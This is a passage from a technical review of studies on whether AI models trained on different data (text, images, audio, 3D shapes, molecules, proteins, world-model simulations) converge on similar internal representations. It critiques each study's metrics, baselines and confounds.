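R² also depends on how widely the alignment scores are spread. Within one column of the results table, every benchmark uses the same models and the same alignment scores, so a lower R² means larger errors. The spread may differ between columns, so a lower R² in one column than in another doesn't necessarily mean larger errors. The team also tested 20 post-trained models, meaning models with further training such as instruction tuning, and found even lower values, from −12.5 to −3.6 on the four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Those models may follow the line less closely, or their alignment scores may vary less.

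### Pretrained and post-trained models

Post-training could pull a model's representation away from images, which would make a general trend appear to have stopped. Koepke and colleagues reject this explanation because the trend line for older models also doesn't fit 25 new models that had only pretraining. Their argument is reasonable for the four benchmarks where the trend breaks down. The older models also include the BLOOMZ family, which had post-training.

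On HellaSwag and Wikitext, R² is positive for all 36 new models together but negative for the pretrained and post-trained groups separately. Pooling can have this effect if the line correctly predicts the difference between two groups but not the differences within them. If the pooled set consisted of these two groups, the Wikitext values would imply that the gap between the group averages accounts for at least 60 per cent of the variance in alignment. But the groups contain 45 models in total, not 36, so the change in sign may instead arise because they include different models from the pooled set. In either case, the partial success on these two benchmarks depends on which new models are included.

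### RSA and CKA

Koepke and colleagues repeated the check with RSA and linear CKA, both calibrated by shuffling.

| Benchmark | RSA, old | RSA, new | CKA, old | CKA, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.60 | −0.26 | 0.21 | −0.42 |
| Wikitext | 0.69 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.31 |
| ARC | 0.57 | −0.63 | 0.18 | −0.75 |
| GSM8K | 0.24 | −1.43 | 0.05 | −1.22 |
| MMLU | 0.26 | −0.62 | 0.05 | −0.49 |
| LogiQA2 | 0.33 | −1.11 | 0.09 | −1.28 |

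Under both CKA and RSA, the trend line from the older models does not fit the newer models on any of the six benchmarks. The researchers point out that CKA showed hardly any trend among the older models, so the CKA result is weak evidence about the forecast. RSA did show a clear trend on HellaSwag, Wikitext and ARC, but the newer models don't continue it.

The team also fitted LOWESS curves to all 55 models. LOWESS fits each part of a curve mainly to nearby points, so it doesn't assume a straight line. For both measures and all four DINOv2 sizes, the curves flattened over the new models' range of scores. This is more direct evidence of a plateau than the negative R² values.

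### Text prediction and reasoning

The results may differ between benchmarks because alignment rises with a model's skill at predicting text, while recent models have improved mostly at other things.

The plots in the April preprint appear to list the models in order of score. By that order, Llama-3.1-70B is the only new model that beats Llama-3-70B on HellaSwag or on Wikitext. Fourteen new models beat it on GSM8K, eight on ARC, seven on LogiQA2 and four on MMLU. Koepke and colleagues call HellaSwag and Wikitext increasingly saturated, but the HellaSwag accuracies in the plot only reach around two-thirds, so the new models are not close to a perfect score under this scoring.

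The positive R² values on HellaSwag and Wikitext therefore come almost entirely from models within the old range. The old relationship still roughly holds there, but these results barely test whether alignment keeps rising beyond that range. If alignment depends mainly on how well a model predicts text, there was little reason to expect higher alignment from these models.

On MMLU, 32 of the 36 new models score no higher than Llama-3-70B, so the MMLU result is not mainly a failure of extrapolation either. Many newer models reach a given MMLU score with far fewer parameters than older ones. In the preprint's ordering, Qwen3-4B beats Llama-2-70B on MMLU but does worse than OLMo-1B on Wikitext. If alignment follows text prediction, a model like Qwen3-4B should fall well below the old MMLU line.

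Huh and colleagues found that GSM8K scores stayed low at first as alignment rose, then climbed steeply, so a straight line was never likely to fit well. With the axes swapped, alignment rises steeply while GSM8K scores are still near zero, then changes little as the scores climb, so the original plot already suggested that alignment would flatten out.

A regression with both Wikitext and MMLU scores as predictors would test this explanation. If adding MMLU to Wikitext did not improve the prediction, we would not expect better reasoning alone to raise alignment. Even then, Wikitext and the image captions both come from Wikipedia, so some of the link between Wikitext scores and alignment could reflect familiarity with Wikipedia.

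Errors in the benchmark scores could also flatten the trend. The researchers used the default settings of a standard testing program. In the preprint's plots, Qwen3-32B ranks below Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, and gpt-oss-20b ranks between two small BLOOMZ models on HellaSwag. These rankings are implausible as measures of ability. Some newer models probably need a chat format or a chance to reason before they answer.

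### Better captions

Short captions may give a stronger language model too little information to use. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* tests this by comparing 21 generative language models from the BLOOMZ, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families with DINOv3 on several sets of 1,024 captioned images.

The CC3M images come from the web and have short synthetic captions here. DOCCI has long, detailed descriptions written by people. The table gives the correlation between mutual kNN and benchmark score, with a 95 per cent interval calculated as if the 21 models were independent.

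| Captions | Benchmark | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | MMLU | 0.26 | −0.19 to 0.62 |
| Wikipedia | MMLU | 0.46 | 0.04 to 0.74 |
| DOCCI, shortest summaries | MMLU | 0.59 | 0.21 to 0.81 |
| DOCCI, full descriptions | MMLU | 0.66 | 0.32 to 0.85 |
| DOCCI, full descriptions | ARC | 0.73 | 0.44 to 0.88 |

The paper concludes that the trend persists for newer models when captions are clean and informative. The correlations are consistent with this, but their intervals overlap heavily. The same models appear in every row, so a better test of whether captions matter would be to resample the models and recompute the difference in correlation between two rows.

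The paper also argues that caption length alone doesn't explain the trend, because the trend persisted when Qwen3-8B summarised the DOCCI descriptions to about 10 per cent of their length. But in the printed example, the summary is about a fifth as long as the original, with about 35 words compared with 177. It still mentions a teddy bear's hat, its bow and the paddle beside it, which is far more detail than a typical Wikipedia caption contains.

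GSM8K scores had no significant correlation with alignment even on DOCCI, so poor captions can't be the whole reason for the weak GSM8K result. The paper suggests that MMLU and ARC depend on knowledge about the world that images also reflect, whereas arithmetic has less to do with what things look like.

These correlations don't show whether alignment has reached a plateau. The 21 models include weak, older ones such as BLOOMZ, and a large gap between weak and strong models can produce a high correlation even if alignment has stopped rising among the strongest. The best test would be to fit a line to the older models' results on DOCCI and then check whether the models stronger than Llama-3-70B fall on it.

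### The fixed vision model

A language model can't keep getting closer to a vision model that arranges images partly by details no caption mentions. The forecast is about what happens as both kinds of model improve, but Koepke and colleagues improved only the language models. They saw the same levelling-off with all four DINOv2 sizes, so a single weak encoder probably isn't the cause. However, the four models belong to one family and share a training method, so they could share a limit.

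Larger vision models might behave differently. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) examines text representations inside vision models. Among self-supervised models, it found clear transfer between images and text in deep layers only at 7 billion parameters. This result is a reason to test a larger vision encoder, but it doesn't show that one would restore the trend, because it uses a different measurement from mutual kNN. Koepke and colleagues leave scaling vision and language models together to future work.

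Alignment could still have a real limit, which would explain the flat LOWESS curves and be consistent with the gap between image-text scores and the same-modality ceiling. But the check hasn't ruled out more ordinary causes. Evidence for a limit would be much stronger if alignment stayed flat with detailed captions, larger vision models and language models that predict text better than Llama-3-70B.

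### Related models are not independent observations

The 55 language models come from 13 families. Models in a family usually share training data, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and many design choices, so if one aligns unusually well, the others probably do too. Some families also overlap. DeepSeek made its distilled models by training existing Qwen and Llama models further, so a model labelled "DeepSeek" may be closely related to one labelled "Llama".

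The original trend line is less certain than one fitted to 19 independent models, because its 19 models come from only eight product lines, such as BLOOMZ and OpenLLaMA. For MMLU, with an R² of 0.43, 19 independent models would give a 95 per cent interval for the slope of about 59 per cent either side of the estimate. With eight independent observations and the same R², the interval would be about 115 per cent either side and would include zero. The R² for the new models is calculated as if the old line were exact, so the line's failure to fit them may come partly from a poorly estimated slope.

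Shared ancestry also weakens the evidence for a plateau. Several related models with similar scores can make a curve look flat, even though they provide little more evidence than a single model would. The confidence bands around the LOWESS curves are too narrow unless the resampling keeps each model family together.

Linguists have the same problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a hierarchical model that gives each language family its own component and each language another. It finds a correlation across families between the position of affixes (prefixes and suffixes) and the type of adposition (prepositions or postpositions), but can't determine whether the correlation also holds within families. For AI models, a simple version would be

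$$a_{ij}=\alpha_j+\beta p_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the alignment of model $i$ in family $j$, $p_{ij}$ is its benchmark score, $\alpha_j$ is the family's own starting level and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error. The slope $\beta$ then depends on comparisons between relatives, so a family with unusually low alignment can't create or hide a trend.

Koepke and colleagues have data on several sizes of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, so they could estimate a slope within each family without running any new models. Gemma 3 needs separate treatment because its larger versions were also trained on images.

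### The newest models tested

OLMo 3 and gpt-oss-20b, both from 2025, are among the newest language models in the 55-model check, and the largest models have 70 billion parameters. The later 21-model check also uses openly available models, including Qwen3. Neither check covers the frontier models of late 2026. The protocol requires the vectors from every layer, which developers of closed models don't normally release, so outside researchers could extend the trend only with newer open-weight models.

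## Tests in audio, video, molecules and proteins

Image and language models might have similar representations only because their training data reflect the same human interests. Tests on other kinds of data, such as molecules, can help rule this out, because a molecule's energy doesn't depend on how anyone describes it.

### Sound and video

Shortly before Huh and colleagues published their hypothesis, Ngo and Kim (2024), in *What Do Language Models Hear?*, tested whether models trained only on text represent how things sound. They trained linear maps on 70 of the 100 most common classes in FSD50K, a collection of about 50,000 labelled sound clips. The maps bring the text vector for a phrase such as "the sound of harmonica" close to the audio vectors for harmonica clips. They then used the maps to find the closest of 144 class names for clips from the other 30 classes. The right name would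 be among the top three by chance 2.08 per cent of the time.

Most language models did much better than chance. Larger models almost always beat smaller ones from the same family, but the trend didn't hold across families. Even word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector, sometimes beat far more sophisticated models. The table shows results for GPT-2-XL, the best language model in the study, paired with the audio model AudioMAE.

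| Held-out class | Right name ranked first | Right name in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Female speech | 75% | 93% |
| Bass guitar | 19% | 78% |
| Stream | 9% | 64% |
| Fireworks | 4% | 55% |
| Harmonica | 2% | 23% |

The maps often found the right region but not the right name, which fits the view that models of different modalities share mainly coarse structure. But the candidates included the 70 training classes, whose names the maps had been trained to place close to similar sounds. A bass guitar clip would therefore tend to match "electric guitar" first, even if the two models also shared finer structure.

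Koepke and colleagues extended their gallery experiment to sound and video. They compared the language model Gemma-2-9B with the video encoder VideoMAE-v2 and the audio encoder Dasheng, using 100,000 captioned items for each. They kept 1,000 queries fixed and increased the gallery from 1,000 to 100,000 items. As with pictures, agreement fell at $k=1$ and $k=10$ but stayed stable at $k=n/100$.

Koepke and colleagues also used galleries of 1,000 items to test whether better language models align more closely. The trend was slightly upward for video and essentially flat for audio. They suggest that the audio captions may be too short for a better language model to make a difference.

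The flat trend could also be due to the audio encoder, Dasheng, which learns by filling in masked parts of recordings. Ngo and Kim found that AudioMAE, which learns in a similar way, matched language models better after further training on sound labels. Larger Qwen3 models aligned better with a different audio encoder under Wang and colleagues' HEAR cue. A flat trend with one encoder and bare captions is therefore weak evidence that alignment with sound doesn't grow with capability.

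### Three-dimensional shapes

Vision models learn from flat pictures of a three-dimensional world, so models trained directly on 3D shapes are a natural comparison. In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, Hadgi, Moschella and colleagues (2025) trained three 3D encoders without text or pictures on Objaverse, a collection of over 800,000 shapes. They then tried to match 500 new shapes to their captions.

They first fitted an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) from one representation to the other, using 30,000 known pairs. In a second version, they used the known pairs to find the 50 directions in each representation that correlate most strongly with the other, and fitted the map using only those directions. The table gives the share of shapes matched correctly. PointBERT is one of the three encoders trained only on shapes. OpenShape learned from shapes, pictures and text together, so its result shows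 what is possible with joint training.

| Text encoder | PointBERT, all directions | PointBERT, 50 shared directions | OpenShape, 50 shared directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 15.8% | 30.8% | 67.6% |
| RoBERTa | 7.8% | 23.2% | 55.2% |
| BERT | 6.4% | 15.6% | 45.0% |

Random guessing would get 0.2 per cent right. CLIP's text encoder learned from captioned pictures, so the results for RoBERTa and BERT are better evidence about models trained separately. PointBERT clearly shares information with those two encoders as well, but finding it takes many known pairs. In this respect, the 3D shapes resemble the CT scans that Sun and colleagues could match only after stretching the shared directions. Restricting the map to the shared directions didn't help on every measure. With the encoder SparseConv, it lowered the chance of finding the right RoBERTa caption among the top five from 20.0 to 16.8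 per cent.

Hadgi and colleagues conclude that encoders trained only on 3D data align very weakly with text. It is unclear whether the alignment would remain weak with more training data, because 800,000 shapes is a small number compared with the 142 million images used to train DINOv2.

### Models of molecules and materials

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test outside images and text, reported in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. They compared 59 models, grouped here by the input they take.

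| Input | Examples | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of atoms in space | Orb, UMA, MACE | 34 |
| Molecules written as text | Molformer, ChemBERTa | 4 |
| Molecules or coordinates given to general language models | Qwen3, gpt-oss-20b | 9 |
| Protein sequences | ESM2, ESMC | 7 |
| Protein structures | ProteinMPNN, ESM-IF1 | 4 |
| Random baseline | | 1 |

The list has fewer than 59 independent models. The nine language-model entries are three models with three kinds of prompt each, and two protein models are each listed twice, once for sequences and once for structures. The abstract also mentions graph-based models, but the list doesn't classify any model as graph-based.

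Most of the models that take atomic positions as input are interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Chemists use these potentials as a fast substitute for density functional theory (DFT), an approximate but slow quantum calculation.

The researchers sampled 50,000 structures from each dataset and used each model's last hidden layer, averaging over atoms where necessary. Using one fixed layer avoids inflating the scores by searching for the best-matching pair of layers. Their main measure was CKNNA with $k=25$, which adds up the similarities of neighbours that two models share.

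The closest parallel to images and captions is a test on QM9, a dataset of about 134,000 small organic molecules. Some models take each molecule's atomic coordinates as input, while others take its SMILES string, a notation in which ethanol is written "CCO". The two kinds of model aligned, most strongly when the coordinate model was an Orb model. Alignment scores between the two kinds were lower than between models with the same kind of input, but higher than the best image-text scores in the original study. The neighbourhoods were smaller than in that study, at 0.05 per cent of the gallery instead of 1 per cent, which usually makes agreement harder.

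SMILES strings are far more complete descriptions than captions. A string specifies which atoms are bonded, and because the molecules in QM9 are close to their lowest-energy shapes, this largely determines the atomic positions. Missing information therefore can't explain much of the gap between string and coordinate models. Training data could explain some of it, because the string models were trained on molecules and most of the coordinate models on crystals.

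General language models represented SMILES strings much as the specialised string models did. When the researchers gave them lists of atomic coordinates instead, the representations were close to noise. In one example, Qwen3 miscounted the carbon atoms in a list it had just written. The coordinates contained the relevant information, but the model couldn't extract it. A low alignment score can therefore reflect an unfamiliar input format, even when the model handles the same molecules well in another format.

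### Accuracy and agreement

Edamadaka and colleagues tested for convergence by comparing each materials model's accuracy with its similarity to UMA Medium, the most accurate model. They used OMat24, a dataset of inorganic materials, and measured accuracy by how well each model predicts energy.

The models had learned from DFT calculations with different settings, which shift the energies depending on the elements present. To put them on a common scale, the researchers fitted a linear prediction from the number of atoms of each element and subtracted it:

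$$\Delta E(x)=E(x)-\left(w^{\top}c(x)+b\right)$$

Here $c(x)$ lists the element counts of structure $x$, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each model and for the true energies. A model's error is the average difference between its $\Delta E$ and the true one over 1,000 structures. The correction also means that a model gets no credit for the easy part of the task, which is knowing the average contribution of each element.

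More accurate models were more similar to UMA Medium, as the convergence claim predicts. But shared training data could produce the same trend. UMA's training data included OMat24. Any other model trained on OMat24 should predict OMat24 energies well, and may also resemble UMA because both were trained on the same structures.

The paper's own results make this a serious concern. On familiar materials, models that shared only their training data were more alike than models that shared only their architecture. For example, an eSEN model trained on the OMat24 dataset was closer to a model with a different architecture trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on the MPTrj dataset. Of the 34 entries that take atomic positions as input, 30 were trained on OMat24, MPTrj or both.

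Comparing models within a family partly solves this problem. The EquiformerV2 models trained only on OMat24 have 31, 87 and 154 million parameters. Edamadaka and colleagues report that the larger, more accurate models also had representations more similar to UMA's. Differences in training data can't explain that trend, but there are only three models, and the effect of accuracy can't be separated from that of size.

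Using the last hidden layer could also raise the measured similarity. This layer comes just before the output, so an accurate model must encode the energy there in a form that is easy to read out. Two accurate models could then look alike partly because both encode the energy. Repeating the analysis on middle layers, or after removing the direction that best predicts energy, would show how much else they share.

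Training constraints also affect alignment. Orb V3 has conservative versions, which derive forces from the predicted energy, and direct versions, which predict forces separately. The conservative versions are also trained with a penalty that encourages predictions to behave correctly when the structure is rotated. They aligned strongly with models that have this behaviour built into their architecture, while the direct versions without the penalty aligned weakly. The two kinds have nearly the same number of parameters, and both come in versions trained on the same data, so neither size nor data explains the difference.

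The researchers found a similar accuracy trend on QM9, where the most accurate model was a conservative Orb V3. The exception was MACE-OFF, which predicted energies well but was unlike the other accurate models. The researchers interpret this as a "local optimum", a solution that works on QM9 but transfers poorly, and note that Orb V3 does much better on a broader set of chemical tests. However, MACE-OFF is the only interatomic potential on the list trained purely on molecules, which could explain the difference equally well. Counting accurate models as evidence for convergence when they agree, but as overfitted when they disagree, would make the hypothesis impossible to disprove. Choosing independent tests of transfer in advance would avoid this problem.

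### Chance, width and neighbourhood size

Edamadaka and colleagues include a random baseline but describe neither a shuffling test nor a correction for width. This hardly matters for CKNNA, because its chance level is at most about that of mutual kNN, here 0.0005, if no item counts as its own neighbour.

The researchers varied the number of neighbours, $k$, from 2 to 2,500 on sAlex, a dataset of crystals. Scores rose with $k$, but the ranking of model pairs stayed mostly the same. They conclude that their results also apply at the global scale. That conclusion is too strong, because even 2,500 neighbours are only 5 per cent of the gallery. The test does show that the ranking doesn't depend on coarse neighbourhoods, since it was mostly the same at $k=2$, where each neighbourhood covers 0.004 per cent of the gallery.

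Their global measure, distance correlation, needs more care. It centres each model's table of distances and correlates the two tables. Like uncorrected CKA, it includes each item paired with itself, which inflates the score. For normally distributed features with effective dimension $\gamma$, a calculation like the one for CKA gives

$$\text{chance level}\approx\frac{4\gamma}{n+4\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=100$, this is 0.008 for 50,000 structures but 0.29 for 1,000. The plot of accuracy against agreement on QM9 uses distance correlation on 1,000 molecules. If models differ in effective dimension, some of the differences in that plot could come from chance similarity. Using all 50,000 molecules would largely remove this problem.

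Chemical composition is a more important baseline than chance, because two materials made of the same elements are likely to be neighbours in any competent model. A full shuffle of the pairs can't detect whether models have converged partly on the chemical formula. To test this, researchers could treat the table of element counts as a representation and measure its CKNNA with each model. If the counts alone reached much of the score between two good models, the formula would account for part of their convergence.

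### Agreement on unfamiliar structures

Edamadaka and colleagues also found a case in which models agreed while performing poorly.

They treated OMat24 as familiar data for the materials models and OMol25 as unfamiliar. OMol25 contains over 100 million structures, including biomolecules, electrolytes and metal complexes. To compare how much information two representations share, they used information imbalance. For each item, take its nearest neighbour in model A and find that neighbour's rank $r^B$ in model B, where rank 1 is the closest. Averaging over all $n$ items gives

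$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{n}\,\langle r^B\rangle$$

The value is close to 0 when A's nearest neighbours are also very close in B, and about 1 when A's neighbours give no information about B. Researchers can compute the measure from A to B and from B to A, so it can show that one representation contains the information in another but not the reverse.

On the familiar materials, strong models had similar representations, while weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other. This matches what Huh and colleagues found among 78 vision models. On the unfamiliar molecules, almost all models performed poorly, yet nearly all pairs had low information imbalance in both directions. Similarity between models there depended more on architecture than on training data.

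Models can agree because they have all lost the same information. Ethanol and dimethyl ether both have the formula C₂H₆O, but their atoms are connected differently and their energies differ. If several models trained on crystals represent small molecules poorly and encode only which elements are present, each would give the two molecules the same vector. The models' representations would match perfectly, but none of them could tell the molecules apart. Better models would separate the two but might do so in different ways, which would lower their agreement.

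Local agreement, measured by CKNNA, moved in the opposite direction. It was lower on the unfamiliar molecules than on the familiar materials, while distance correlation was higher. These results are compatible because two models can have a low information imbalance without sharing many close neighbours. If an item's nearest neighbour in one model has an average rank of 500 among 50,000 in the other, information imbalance is only 0.02, which suggests nearly identical representations. Yet the two models might share almost none of the item's 25 nearest neighbours. The models therefore arrange unfamiliar molecules similarly overall but differ in which ones they place closest together.

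The evidence that the shared representation contains little information is less direct. Edamadaka and colleagues infer the lack of information from high agreement together with high energy errors. The OMol25 energies come from a different DFT method than the materials energies do, so some of the error may come from the labels. A diverse dataset also makes broad agreement easy, because any model can separate a large biomolecule from a small electrolyte.

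The paper's estimates of intrinsic dimension don't suggest a simple collapse either. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of variables needed to describe how the items are arranged. The estimates were about 10 for OMat24 and OMol25 and about 5 for QM9. A representation that recorded only a molecule's size and a few other basic properties should have a lower value, unless noise raised it. Training simple classifiers to recover chemical properties from each representation would measure the lost information directly.

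### Protein sequences and structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the sequence largely determines the shape. Edamadaka and colleagues compared models that read sequences with models that read structures, using 50,000 entries from the Protein Data Bank. Pairs of sequence and structure models aligned nearly twice as strongly as the best pairs of string and coordinate models for small molecules.

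This is the highest agreement between different kinds of input in the study, but all four structure entries on the list come from models that learned from paired structures and sequences. ESM3 and ProstT5 each handle both in one network. ESM-IF1 and ProteinMPNN read structures, but were trained to predict the matching sequence. This makes the four models more like CLIP than DINOv2, so a structure model trained without sequences would be a better test.

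Near-duplicates could also raise the scores. The Protein Data Bank often has many entries for the same protein, for instance with different molecules bound to it. The researchers don't describe removing these near-duplicates. Repeating the comparison with only one entry from each group of closely related proteins would show how much agreement remains.

### World models

A world model predicts how an environment will change in response to an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models become alike when they start from different visual features. The researchers used five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze, pushing an object and moving a rope.

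Each model has a frozen image encoder and a six-layer predictor. The predictor learns to predict the next frame's features from the encoder's features for recent frames and the actions taken. Li and colleagues changed only the encoder, using four sizes of DINOv2, SigLIP, MAE and an older convolutional network, ResNet18. They measured mutual kNN between the predictors' hidden layers, with the fully trained DINOv2-small model as the reference.

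The other DINOv2 models were the most similar to the reference throughout. The SigLIP and MAE models became more similar to it in most tasks over ten passes through the training data (epochs), while the ResNet model stayed very different. With further training, up to about 50 epochs, similarity sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes levelled off.

The predictors might agree only because the encoders already did, so the researchers also compared the encoders' raw features. After one epoch, the predictors usually agreed less than the raw features did, but their agreement often rose again by the tenth. Predictors didn't generally become more similar to their own encoders over those epochs. This is good evidence that training on prediction creates some new agreement. The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because consecutive frames of a simulation are nearly identical and would be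 neighbours in almost any model.

The ResNet result complicates the link between ability and agreement. In the maze, the ResNet model reached its goal 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the three larger DINOv2 models (72 to 74 per cent), even though it was the furthest from the reference and they were the closest. A model can therefore plan well without the shared representation, at least in this simple task.

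Li and colleagues also tested whether one predictor can use another's representation. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only the small networks connecting them. The table gives the share of successful plans in PointMaze and Wall, a harder navigation task.

| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
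| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

On their own, the DINOv2-small, SigLIP and MAE models had success rates of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.56 in Wall. The researchers attribute the failures in the last two rows to MAE's weaker planning, since a connecting network can't supply information that MAE's early layers lack. But MAE's own later layers reach 0.56 from the same early layers, so those early layers must contain much of the necessary information. The other models' later layers couldn't use it through the small connecting network.

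The paper's "retention score" also makes the joined models look better than they are, because it divides the joined model's success rate by the product of the two original rates. For SigLIP joined to MAE in Wall, this gives $0.50/(0.86\times0.56)$, or 1.04, although the joined model does worse than either original. Dividing by the lower of the two original rates would give 0.89.

The predictors in each task share an architecture, a training objective and an environment. Their agreement shows that prediction can partly override differences between visual encoders, but not that models with different experience would converge.

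Simulations record the exact position and speed of every object, which photographs don't, so researchers could measure mutual kNN between a predictor's hidden layers and the true states. They would have to choose how to weight differences in position against differences in speed. If better predictors came closer to the true states as well as to each other, that would support convergence on the world itself. If they came closer only to each other, the cause would more likely be their shared design and training.
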